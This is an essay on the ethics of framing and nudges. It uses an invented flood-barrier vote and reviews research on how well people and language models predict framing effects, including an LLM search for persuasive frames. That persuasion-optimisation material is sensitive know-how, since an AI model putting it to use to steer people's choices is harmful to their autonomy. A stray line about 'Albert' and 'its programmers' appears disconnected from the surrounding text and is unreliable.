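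Most people would find the spray more troubling than a shelf of salads at eye level. But chemistry already influences people's choices. Salty food, for example, raises the level of a brain hormone that makes people thirsty, and thirst affects what they buy. So the spray, too, arguably just replaces one chemical influence with another. The new influence is deliberate and pushes in a different direction, but the same is true of most nudges, and people who defend nudges as just replacing one influence with another have to say that this difference doesn't matter.

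Douglas considers two ways to separate the cases. The first is that the spray might be stronger or feel different, but the staff could choose a dose that removed both differences. The second, more promising, is that the spray interferes directly with people's bodies. But the right against bodily interference usually rests on deeper rights over one's own person, and critics say that nudges infringe those too. Defenders answer that influencing people's motives is acceptable if they know such methods exist, can easily avoid them, and the methods don't exploit some irrationality. The spray could meet all of these conditions and still seem wrong.

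This doesn't prove that nudges are wrong. Douglas allows that their defenders could accept the spray, concede that some nudges wrong people, find a better argument about the body, or insist without further argument that the two differ.

Reliable prediction doesn't make the choice any easier. Suppose Carolyn knows what her customers will eat with the spray and without it. If a setting deserves no credit for being unmodified, neither, it seems, does clean air, and she only has to decide which lunch is better. Ivanković and Moles could answer that drugging people wrongs them in a way that moving the salads does not, but that answer doesn't depend on prediction. Douglas notes that if refraining from an intervention counted as the same kind of influence as carrying it out, the defence would apply to any intervention. A manager who knows what her customers will eat if she doesn't threaten them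 still shouldn't threaten them. Acting and refraining can be morally close only if the action is acceptable on other grounds.

Most frames probably pass that test. "Holds" and "overtopped" both affect voters through being read, and there is no unframed notice equivalent to clean air. But Douglas points out that a substitute of the same kind can still push people in a different direction. A customer who mildly but autonomously prefers unhealthy food may find that the old layout suited him and the new one works against him. In the flood town, replacing frame D with frame A only changes the wording, but it raises support from 52%, about where careful thought would put it, to 64%. Ivanković and Moles would classify an objection to this as one about content, so their argument allows voters to make it and defends the informant less fully than it first appears to.

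### Permission to look at the forecast

Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* responds to critics who say that influence is inevitable but intentional influence is not. They object that a choice architect who shapes choices on purpose substitutes her own judgement for other people's. Pedersen replies that because choice architects will contribute to people's choices anyway, they may consider what they are promoting. Unlike Ivanković and Moles's argument, this one doesn't require intention to matter less when effects are predictable.

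This is convincing about taking the forecast into account. A surgeon's words will affect a frightened patient whether or not she considers how, so it would be perverse to forbid her to consider it. But she can use the forecast in quite different ways. She might drop a wording because it would scare him out of an operation he wants, or she might try one wording after another until she finds the one most likely to get his signature. She contributes to his choice either way, so that fact can't be what makes the second use acceptable.

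## Can a speaker who foresees every reaction find a neutral way to speak?

A speaker who doesn't want to steer anyone might look for words that affect people only through the facts they convey. If she found them, it wouldn't matter how well she could predict the effects of other wordings. But we can't say which of the four flood notices is closest to neutral until we decide what to compare them with.

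### Neutral compared with what?

Comparing a notice with silence is a strange test of neutrality, because it mixes up the effect of the fact with the effect of the wording. Suppose that 57% of voters would support the barrier if the agency published nothing. By this test, frame C is the most neutral of the four, with a forecast of 58%. But the voters don't yet know how often the barrier fails, and some of them ought to change their minds when they find out.

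Customary wording is an easier standard to apply, and it keeps an informant from tailoring her words to the occasion. But a custom can favour one side as much as a new wording can. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, takes much the same view as Ivanković and Moles: in settings people have designed, an arrangement deserves no credit for being left alone if changing it would cost nothing. (He allows that a change may bring risks or upset legitimate expectations. Readers who are used to one format might misread another.)

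One could also use the average over the available frames, which is 55%. A and B are each 9 points away from it, and C and D are each 3 points away, so by this standard the speaker should give both sentences, in either order. But the average depends on which frames are listed. Adding "It holds in 19 years of 20", with a forecast of 65%, raises the average to 57%, and a partisan could keep adding positive frames to raise it further.

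The reference belief is a better standard because it concerns what the audience would conclude from the facts. It favours D, at 52%. But someone has to estimate what people would believe after careful thought, and an informant who likes the barrier may set that estimate too high. Neutral motives and neutral results also don't always go together, since the scrupulous official aims at a neutral result, while the editor doesn't aim at one and leaves support 13 points too high.

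### What readers learn from the choice of words

These standards presuppose that frames with the same content give listeners the same information, which is often false. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) calls two frames "information equivalent" if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Two sentences can be true in the same circumstances and still fail this condition, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

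Suppose that engineers who are confident in the barrier write "holds" 80% of the time and "overtopped" 20% of the time, while worried engineers write "holds" only 40% of the time. A voter who starts out thinking confidence and worry equally likely should, on reading "holds", put the chance that the engineers are confident at two in three, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). On reading "overtopped", the voter should put it at one in four, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6). More generally, if K is any background fact that makes a speaker more likely to choose frame A over frame B, then

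P(K | the speaker chose A) > P(K | the speaker chose B).

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, accept that whatever follows from a sentence also follows from any logically equivalent one, but point out that a speaker can't convey a fact without choosing how to phrase it. The voter learns that the agency *said* the barrier holds in 95 years of 100, and saying that is not equivalent to saying that it is overtopped in 5.

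Their experiments suggest that speakers choose to mention whatever turned up more often than they expected. Participants rolled a secretly weighted die six times and described the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with the colours reversed. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the outcome as black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

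Listeners respond to this pattern. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Both glasses then fit either description, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the one that had started out full. The same thing happened when the request used quarters instead of halves, and follow-up questions suggested that the participants did not know what the experiment was about.

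A frame can reveal the speaker's opinion too. Participants who read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to describe it by its success rate than those who read about a hopeless team with the same proportion of successful projects.

It is less clear how far this explains Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes for a committee. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording gave some clue to the speaker's preference. But participants usually described the gamble by both lives and deaths, unlike in the original problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much information leaks there.

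If even a perfectly rational voter can have reason to respond differently to A and B, every frame may have some effect beyond its literal content, whatever the audience. *On glasses half full or half empty* therefore supports revising the principle of invariance so that it applies only when the implicit information also stays the same. Some of the 18-point gap between A and B may also be reasonable, because a voter who correctly takes "holds" as a sign that the barrier does better than most isn't making a mistake, even though the reference belief depends on the content alone and leaves that sign out.

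However, this inference is reliable only if speakers usually choose their words for the reason the listener assumes. The editor prints "holds" because it is short, so a voter who concludes that the engineers are confident has been misled by accident, and a partisan can mislead the same voter on purpose. This weakens an argument in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that logically equivalent frames cannot deceive, because neither contains information that the other lacks. A furniture seller who says that 90% of his couches last more than five years may well lead a customer to think this is unusually good, when most couches do better.

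If readers use the wording to guess how the barrier compares with others, a partial remedy is to tell them. The agency could add, for instance, that water overtops similar barriers in 7 years of 100, which would leave readers less to guess. This adds to the content, so it may change the reference belief, and the agency has to pick a fair comparison.

### Giving both sentences

An informant who gives both sentences still has to choose their order, and so chooses between 58% and 52% support. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* discusses whether a doctor could give both figures and then tell the patient about order effects, and raises the possibility that this would bring the problem back at another level. It might, but the problem could get smaller each time. Going from one sentence to two cut the gap from 18 points to 6. If a warning about order cut it by two thirds again, support would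 be 56% with one order and 54% with the other, and the choice would hardly matter. But the forecasts would be approaching 55%, while careful thought would lead to 51%, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the audience's view more accurate. Readers may also stop reading a flood notice if it includes a paragraph about sentence order.

Ballots pose the same difficulty. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) notes that the order of candidates' names has a small but well-documented effect across a population. Some American states rotate the names from one district or precinct to the next, so that no candidate is at the top everywhere.

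### Drawing lots

Some critics of nudging would go further and leave the choice to chance. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson thinks that whether a nudge is manipulative depends on the nudger's intentions, particularly whether they are trying to control people. Ivanković and Moles quote him as saying that a random layout leaves no one "under anyone else's control".

Suppose the flood agency tosses one coin to choose the wording for the whole town. Support will be either 64% or 46%, depending on how the coin lands. Nobody can predict the vote before then, so the agency can truthfully say that it didn't know. But the coin then decides whether the town keeps its flood barrier, and there is an even chance that the result is the opposite of what careful thought would support.

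The agency could instead toss a coin for each voter. About half would read A and half B, and support would be about 55%. In a town of 10,000 voters, chance would rarely change that figure by more than a percentage point, so the barrier would be safe. The agency would not be steering any particular person, since it couldn't foresee which sentence anyone would get. But it could foresee the result of the vote about as well as if it had chosen the wording itself. Tossing many coins rather than one raises the chance of saving the barrier from 50% to nearly 100%.

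The odds are also up to the agency. If each voter gets frame A with probability q and otherwise gets frame B, support is about

46 + 18q per cent.

Any q above 2/9, or about 22%, saves the barrier. Setting q at 5/18, or about 28%, brings support to exactly 51%, matching the reference belief, which none of the four notices does. So both the partisan and the scrupulous official could use a lottery to get what they want. The result also depends on which frames the lottery includes. With one draw for the whole town, the barrier has a 50% chance of surviving if the draw includes only A and B, and a 75% chance if it includes all four.

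A lottery can stop the wording from conveying anything about the speaker. If voters know that chance picked the words, they have no reason to take "holds" as a sign of confidence, and the gap between the frames' effects should shrink to the part that doesn't come from inference. Leong (2018) predicted a similar change when speakers and listeners have conflicting interests, with speakers no longer choosing frames consistently and listeners no longer drawing different conclusions from them. The agency would need new forecasts for a public lottery, because the old ones are for readers who think somebody chose the words.

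Someone could remove the harmful options before a random draw so that it can't pick one. But Ivanković and Moles point out that this is already a deliberate choice about effects, and they ask why one shouldn't then remove the useless options too. Suppose the agency rules out a fifth frame that would make hundreds of families flee overnight. It might then rule out B because B leads the town to give up a barrier that careful thought would keep. The barrier survives under all the remaining frames, A, C and D, so the draw no longer affects whether the town keeps it.

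The agency doesn't have to go that far. It can exclude one frame for causing panic without excluding another for its effect on the vote, and the draw would still be neutral between the two sides. A more practical objection is that lotteries don't suit every conversation. Ivanković and Moles doubt that a doctor could randomise her words once a patient has come to her for help. She could toss a coin before the appointment, but the patient might be dismayed to learn that this was why she had started with the death rate.

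### Choosing not to know

An informant who finds lotteries too arbitrary could choose the words herself before anyone forecasts their effect. She would have to commit to them before the forecast arrives, for example by sending the notice to the printer, because she would regain control if she could still revise it.

Refusing the forecast protects the excuse "I did not know" only if the editor really didn't know. Grill observes that once designers know research on behaviour exists, they have to either use it or actively avoid it. An editor who has read a little psychology already suspects that "holds" will win more support than "overtopped", so refusing the forecast only keeps her from learning how much more.

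It also matters why she refuses. We think better of an examiner who chooses not to see the names on the papers she marks, because the names have nothing to do with the marks. But if a doctor prescribes a drug without looking at the patient's list of allergies and the patient falls ill, choosing not to look makes her more to blame. The flood forecast involves both kinds of information. Which side will gain has no bearing on how often the barrier fails, so the speaker can ignore it, but it would be irresponsible not to ask whether readers will misunderstand the notice or panic.

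The agency's researchers could therefore tell the writers only part of the forecast: how many people would state the failure rate correctly after reading each version, and whether any version would cause panic, but not how anyone would vote. The writers could then truthfully say they didn't know which side they were helping, and they would still have checked for harm. This seems to be the most defensible kind of chosen ignorance, but a voter can state the failure rate correctly and still feel too confident about the barrier, and the writers would never find out.

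An informant who speaks often eventually learns what effects its framing has. Suppose the agency adopts the rule "good news first" without forecasting any reactions. Over the years, the rule will probably favour keeping whatever the town has already built. Once a councillor points this out, the agency can't keep using the rule and still claim not to know its effect.

### Leaving it to the audience

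On a website, the agency could let voters pick the wording. If 70% of visitors chose A and the rest chose B, a simple calculation would put support at about 59%. But this calculation assumes people who choose A are like everyone else. If most of them already support the barrier, the cheerful wording will change few minds, and the agency will need another forecast that allows for this. The agency would also have to decide which button comes first and what to show people who press neither.

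Even so, people who choose a wording knowing that wording can sway them have less reason to complain that somebody imposed it on them. Wilkinson thinks manipulation may not be wrong at all when its target agrees to it. He has in mind people who know their weaknesses and welcome help with them.

Asking voters for their reasons, as Gregory Mitchell suggests, has a different advantage. The reference belief is what people would reach by careful thought, so a request that makes them think carefully should move support towards it from either side. Giving both sentences need not do this. Suppose that with the request added to the notice, support is 54% under A and 49% under B. Those figures are closer to the reference belief and to each other, but only 54% is a majority, so the choice of wording would still decide the vote.

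Simply making people aware of the wording may do less. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 people read a report saying either that girls do just as well as boys at maths or that boys do just as well as girls. Both versions say the sexes are equal, but the group named second sounds like the standard. The participants then said who was naturally better at maths and which parts of the report had influenced their answer. Among people who did not point to the sentences comparing girls and boys, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among people who did point to them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

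People who noticed the influence of the sentences were still affected by them, but less than people who didn't. The researchers didn't decide who would notice, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. When the sentences compared groups with no stereotype about maths, such as Montanans and Wyomingites, noticing made no such difference. People seem to discount what a sentence implies when they have a reason to reject it, and a voter who reads that a barrier "holds" may have no such reason.

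The philosopher Scott Gelfand defends a similar approach in medicine. Gelfand (2016), in *The Meta‐Nudge*, argues that doctors seeking a patient's consent can avoid many nudges that others consider unavoidable. Gelfand (2022), in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, suggests using a "meta-nudge" to remove or weaken undesirable nudges. For example, a surgeon who knows that quoting a survival rate makes patients more likely to consent might ask the patient to explain in his own words why he wants the operation.

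A meta-nudge is still an influence, and a speaker who predicts well knows what effect it will have. If it makes patients think better, the surgeon can intend that effect without embarrassment. But if she asks for reasons only when a patient seems about to refuse, she is steering her patients by choosing which of them should reconsider. To avoid this, she would have to ask everyone, or at least decide whom to ask before she knew which way they were leaning.

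Methods of getting people to think about a choice can also frame it. Gelfand describes Dr Manuel, whose patient doesn't seem to grasp how serious his cancer is. She tells him that he will live 3 months with chemotherapy, or 1 month if they manage the disease without it. Once he is listening, she admits that she exaggerated and gives the true figures of 6 to 8 months with chemotherapy and 3 or 4 without. He chooses chemotherapy. Gelfand argues that his consent is valid because the lie helped him attend to the decision. But he now hears "6 to 8 months" as an improvement on 3, and might have heard it differently if Dr Manuel had said it first.

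### Saying nothing

If the agency knows that 57% will support the barrier without a notice and it stays silent, it has knowingly let the barrier survive. By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, staying silent is then morally close to acting, and the case is stronger for an agency whose job is to inform people.

Silence can also convey information. If the agency publishes a failure rate for every other barrier in the county, voters will wonder why this one is missing. If the agency offers no frame, campaigners will supply their own, so the forecast of 57% has to account for what voters will read instead.

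An agency that says nothing can at least deny having swayed anyone by its choice of words. But the voters then decide without knowing how often the barrier fails, which is a serious loss to accept for the sake of the agency's clear conscience. Answering only when asked, in the terms of the question, would be more reasonable, though the agency would then adopt whatever frame the questioner used.

### Publishing the forecasts

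The agency could also publish its forecasts, so that voters know as much as it does about how the wording is likely to affect them. But people may react to a forecast. If voters read that 64% will support the barrier, some supporters may decide that it will pass without their votes and stay at home, making the forecast wrong.

Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's on election predictions and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under fairly mild conditions, a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast and still be right.

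Let R(p) be the percentage who will support the barrier under frame A if the agency publishes a forecast of p per cent. The forecast comes true if

R(p) = p.

Both figures lie between 0 and 100. If R has no sudden jumps, R(p) must equal p for at least one value of p. R(0) can't be less than 0 and R(100) can't be more than 100, so the graph of R starts on or above the line where the two figures are equal and ends on or below it. It therefore has to meet the line somewhere.

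For example, suppose that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the barrier half a point of support:

R(p) = 64 − ½(p − 50).

The agency's original forecast of 64% is correct only if it stays private, because publishing it would lower support to 57%. If the agency publishes 59⅓% instead, support will be 59⅓%. To find the figure that will still be correct once published, the agency has to predict how people will react to the forecast as well as to the notice.

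If support jumps suddenly in response to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. For example, if support would be 45% after a forecast of 50% or more, and 55% after a lower one, any exact forecast would be wrong. In a large town, people probably change their minds at different forecast levels, which smooths out the jumps. The agency can also avoid the problem by publishing the result of an earlier test, such as "In our trial, 64% of people who read only this sentence supported the barrier". That statement stays true however people react, but it will still affect the vote, and an informant who predicts reactions well will know how.

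It's also possible for more than one forecast to be accurate. Suppose voters like to be on the winning side, so that support is 40% if the forecast is 45% or less, 60% if the forecast is 55% or more, and in between rises by two points for each point of the forecast. Then the agency will be right whether it publishes 40%, 50% or 60%. The barrier loses the vote if the agency publishes 40% and wins if it publishes 60%. Both forecasts are accurate and the wording of the notice is the same, so the agency can't choose between them on grounds of honesty.

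The forecast of 50% is closest to the reference belief, but it is hard to sustain. If the agency updated its forecast every day to match the latest support, a forecast of 51% would raise support to 52%, then 54%, then 58%, and support would settle at 60% within a few days. A forecast slightly below 50% would lead support to settle at 40%.

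## How precisely can people or machines predict what a frame will do?

The forecasts for the flood notices have so far been exact, but no real informant's forecasts are. How much this matters depends on which part of a forecast is wrong. An informant might know the *direction* of an effect (for example, that "holds" wins more support for the barrier than "overtopped"), its *size* (18 points), or the *ranking* of all four frames (A highest, then C, D and B). She might also know how *one particular voter* will react, which is more than knowing how the town as a whole will react.

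An informant can know some of this without knowing the rest. Someone who expects a gap of 40 points between A and B has the direction right but the size badly wrong. With only two frames, knowing the direction is enough to rank them, but four frames make six pairs, and an informant can be sure how A compares with B while guessing how C compares with D.

### How large and how steady the effects are

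The direction of the best-known framing effect seems well established. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) gave the 1981 disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found the effect again (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*).

The size of the framing effect depends a good deal on how completely the options are described. In the original problem, the description of the safe programme gives only one side of the result, while that of the gamble gives both. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to this mismatch. DeKay later repeated the work with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between options with matching and complete descriptions. The effect was still there, though it is only about half as large as usual when the descriptions are complete.

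According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, the effect disappeared in an earlier experiment by Druckman when the safe option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This seemed to show that complete descriptions remove the effect, but that sentence uses positive and negative wording together, so it removes the contrast between the frames as well as the gap in the information. It is closer to the agency's frames C and D.

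Outside the disease problem, framing effects are often modest. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) titled their meta-analysis of framing in politics *Real, but Limited*. Another meta-analysis, *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, covers 25 studies of messages that stress what people stand to gain or lose. Gain frames raised positive emotions by 0.31 standard deviations, and loss frames raised negative emotions by 0.22. (The standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. A shift of 0.31 takes an average person past about 62% of the comparison group.) The invented gap between frames A and B is about 0.36 on the same scale, which is probably generous but not outlandish. Published averages may also be too high, because striking results are easier to publish and not every meta-analysis of framing corrects for this.

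Small effects can also be unstable. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a message appealing to reciprocity at first seemed to make people more willing to follow health guidelines. About two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, the researchers found no significant effect. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. An informant who relied on the first result couldn't have told whether her forecast had been wrong from the start or had gone out of date.

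### Professionals who barely beat chance

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who write persuasive messages for a living can predict which ones work. They first measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a survey experiment with 67,215 observations. They then collected 22,763 predictions of those effects from 1,524 political practitioners and 63,442 from 21,247 members of the public.

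Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected the messages to have larger effects than they really had, and once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and of those who considered themselves experts on the issue. Inexperience can't explain the result, since Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages. (72% of them were Democrats, so the sample was rather lopsided.)

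Forecasters did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the two expert groups predicted better than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

Neither study tested frames in the strict sense, because the messages differed in content. Guessing that "90% survive" reassures patients may well be easier than guessing which of eight arguments about a political issue will persuade people. Still, step 2 of the numbered argument assumes that the informant knows what each frame will do, and the results make that look doubtful for ordinary press officers.

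An informant can test frames instead of relying on intuition. Broockman and colleagues knew which messages worked because they had tried them on people, and the flood agency could do the same. Suppose it shows each frame to 100 randomly chosen voters, and the forecasts in the original table are correct. By sampling arithmetic, A will come out ahead of B in more than 99% of such trials, and C will come out ahead of D in about 80%. With 1,000 voters for each frame, C will also come out ahead of D more than 99% of the time. So an agency with a modest budget and no psychological insight could learn the ranking, provided voters don't change much between the trial and the vote.

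### Forecasts from language models

A language model may be a quicker and cheaper way to forecast reactions. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects and 105,165 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

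A correlation of 1 means that predictions and results lie on a rising straight line, but they needn't be equal. If a model always predicted twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a model can rank effects, but almost none that it gets their size right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, cite earlier comparisons in which models got the order or direction of effects right but overestimated their size. The people who forecast the effects of the mask messages made much the same mistake.

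GPT-4 also did less well on more complicated questions. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a frame encourages homeowners but annoys tenants. In another project, GPT-4 predicted the results of field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but according to *Simulating Public Opinion* it did worse on studies about gender and studies outside the West.

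*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the newest test and one of the strictest. AI models read the public plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and predicted the effects without web access. The studies' results came out only after the models' training data ended. Screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model tested, was eligible for the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026.

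Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098. For a nearly even vote, those are about 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points. A model that did as well with the flood notices would rarely be wrong about which of A and B wins more support, because they are 18 points apart. It would be much less reliable about C and D, which are 6 points apart.

These errors are small partly because most of the effects were small. Always predicting zero would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra reduced this by a little under half, to 0.021. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could adjust for that variation, the reduction was about 62%. Well-documented trials may also be unusually easy to forecast, and these trials tested economic programmes rather than choices between two words.

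The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each one for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. An informant who has such a forecast knows roughly how likely she is to be wrong about a frame, so she can't plead ignorance by treating every uncertain effect as unknown.

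Forecasts are probably most reliable for familiar kinds of message. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for unseen studies. But in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found that some methods of predicting behaviour from written descriptions of a task rely on accidental patterns in the data. Under new experimental conditions, these predictions can fail badly or even get the direction wrong, and the usual checks don't reveal the problem.

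### Searching for a better frame

Predicting a frame's effect is more useful to a partisan if a machine can also write the frames. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this and tries it out in a small system.

In their model, a sender knows the true state of the world, ω, and a receiver does not. The sender chooses a frame c, which gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c, meaning a probability for each possible state. The sender also sends a signal s, such as a recommendation, following a rule π(s | ω) that gives the chance of each signal in each state. The receiver then updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule,

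μ_c(ω | s) = μ_c(ω) π(s | ω) / Σ μ_c(ω′) π(s | ω′),

where the sum runs over all possible states ω′, and takes whatever action now looks best. A frame therefore influences the receiver only by changing the belief they start from. The theory assumes that the sender has a "belief oracle", which takes any frame and returns the belief it will produce, perhaps with a small error.

Even a tiny error can matter a great deal. Suppose that 33% of defendants are guilty, and that a prosecutor recommends conviction for all of the guilty and half of the innocent. A judge who starts from the correct 33% will work out that a defendant with such a recommendation is very slightly more likely to be innocent (33.5 to 33), and will acquit everyone. If the prosecutor's framing raises the judge's starting belief in guilt to 33⅓%, the odds become even. Assuming that the judge convicts when the odds are even, about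 two thirds of all defendants are now found guilty. (The paper states the prosecutor's rule the other way round, but its figures fit this version.)

Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps almost always occur when the sender cannot change the rule for sending signals, as long as some signal is possible in every state. If the sender can redesign the signals along with the frame, small errors cause only small losses. The flood vote has a similar jump at 50%, so an error of two points could make a difference to the result when support is 51%, but not when it is 64%.

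They also prove that finding the best frame for a fixed signalling rule is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method can solve large cases quickly. This is true even if the sender has a perfect oracle and can make the receiver believe anything. The difficulty comes from the number of possibilities, so a sender with a short list of frames, as a surgeon or a flood agency usually has, can evaluate each one.

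Dütting and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search a longer list. The model wrote a frame, scored its accuracy, and estimated what the receiver would believe after reading it. Ordinary software then calculated how much the sender would gain, and the model used the result to write a better frame.

In one trial, an estate agent called Jeremy introduced himself to two imaginary buyers: Henry, a single man who loves the outdoors, and Lilly, who has three young children and a dog. The best frame for Henry mentioned hiking and presented Jeremy's past work as a contractor as useful for finding low-maintenance homes. It raised Jeremy's expected payoff from 0.30 with his plain profile to 0.40, and the highest payoff any belief could have produced was 0.41. The best frame for Lilly mentioned Jeremy's dog and presented the same experience as useful for finding spacious family homes.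 It raised his expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.42, out of a possible 0.46.

These versions are not strictly frames, because each leaves out some of the profile. The version for Henry also describes Jeremy as specialising in homes for outdoor enthusiasts, which isn't in the profile. Some of the gain may therefore have come from invented details, despite the accuracy check.

The researchers then asked 50 Americans what Henry or Lilly would believe after reading the descriptions. The model again did better on direction than on size, since on average the frames moved answers in the direction it had predicted, but less far. The answers also varied more. But the participants were guessing what a fictional buyer would believe, so this compares two sets of forecasts and doesn't show how real buyers would react.

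### Predicting one reader

Predicting particular people, as Albert did with its programmers, is harder than predicting the average reaction of a town, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Li and Ji gave three small language models profiles of 59,508 people in 62 countries and had them predict each person's answers to questions about climate change. The models were older than most of those Vivalt tested. For individuals, the models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, and simple regressions were off by 23 to 24. For the average effects of 11 climate messages and exercises, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, errors in predicting individuals were almost unrelated to errors in predicting average effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

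A model can be wrong about the level of support in each group and still predict the average effect correctly, because the effect is the difference between the groups and an error that is the same in both cancels out. A model that overestimates support by 10 points under both A and B still gets the gap of 18 points right. A model that is 3 points too high under A and 3 points too low under B has a smaller error in each group, but it puts the gap at 24 points. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that gave the best predictions for individuals, the errors in the average effects grew in 8 of 9 comparisons.

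The models were worst at predicting what people would do. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 in the models' simulated answers. The models seem to have overstated how much people act on their opinions. A forecast of what voters will think of the flood barrier may therefore be more accurate than a forecast of how they will vote.

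Knowing more about each person makes predictions more accurate. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that simulated 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. So some of the apparent prediction error comes from people answering inconsistently.

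Predicting how a frame will change someone's answers is harder to check than predicting the answers themselves. We would need to know what a voter thinks after reading frame A and what the same voter would have thought after reading frame B instead. If we show the voter B two weeks later, any change might come from the frame, from remembering A, or from ordinary wavering. An informant who addresses the same person hundreds of times could vary the frames at random and learn how that person tends to react.

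### Why the order of the frames is enough

The partisan needs much less knowledge than step 2 seems to require. He wants the frame that wins the most support, so he only needs a forecast that ranks that frame first. If f(m) is the true support under frame m, and g is any strictly increasing function, then the frame with the highest g(f(m)) also has the highest f(m). A model that doubles every difference between the frames, or puts every figure 5 points too low, still leads him to choose frame A. Exaggerating the size of effects, the most common fault in these forecasts, therefore doesn't change his choice.

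Steps 3 and 4 can then proceed as before if we replace "64%" with "more support than any other frame would bring", but the doubts about step 4 remain. A reliable ranking of frames is also enough to meet Ivanković and Moles's standard for control.

The ranking doesn't have to be certain either. Suppose an informant who wants to save the barrier must choose between A and B, and has a probability p of knowing which wins more support. If she otherwise picks the wrong one, expected support is

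46 + 18p per cent.

Choosing the wording by coin toss gives an expected 55%. An informant who is right 78% of the time, as GPT-4 was about field experiments, can expect about 60%. One who is right 52% of the time, roughly what "barely better than chance" suggests, can expect 55.4%, so her choice of words will hardly help her even if she is trying just as hard to steer the vote.

An informant who wants to be fair needs a more accurate forecast than one who wants to win. The scrupulous official looks for the frame that brings support closest to the reference belief of 51%, so knowing how the frames rank is not enough. If every forecast is 5 points too low, and the forecasts are 53% for C and 47% for D, the official picks C. True support is then 58%, when D would have given 52%. The partisan's choice stays the same because the error doesn't change the ranking.

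## Do ordinary judgement and the law treat foreseen effects as intended?

An informant who can rank her frames knows which side her choice will help. She might use the frame that helps that side most and say she was only trying to be brief. People judging whether such influence is intentional usually seem to consider first whether its effect was good or bad.

### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, randomly gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other version replaces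 "harm" with "help".

Of those who read the story about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the story about help said he helped it intentionally, though his aim, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories.

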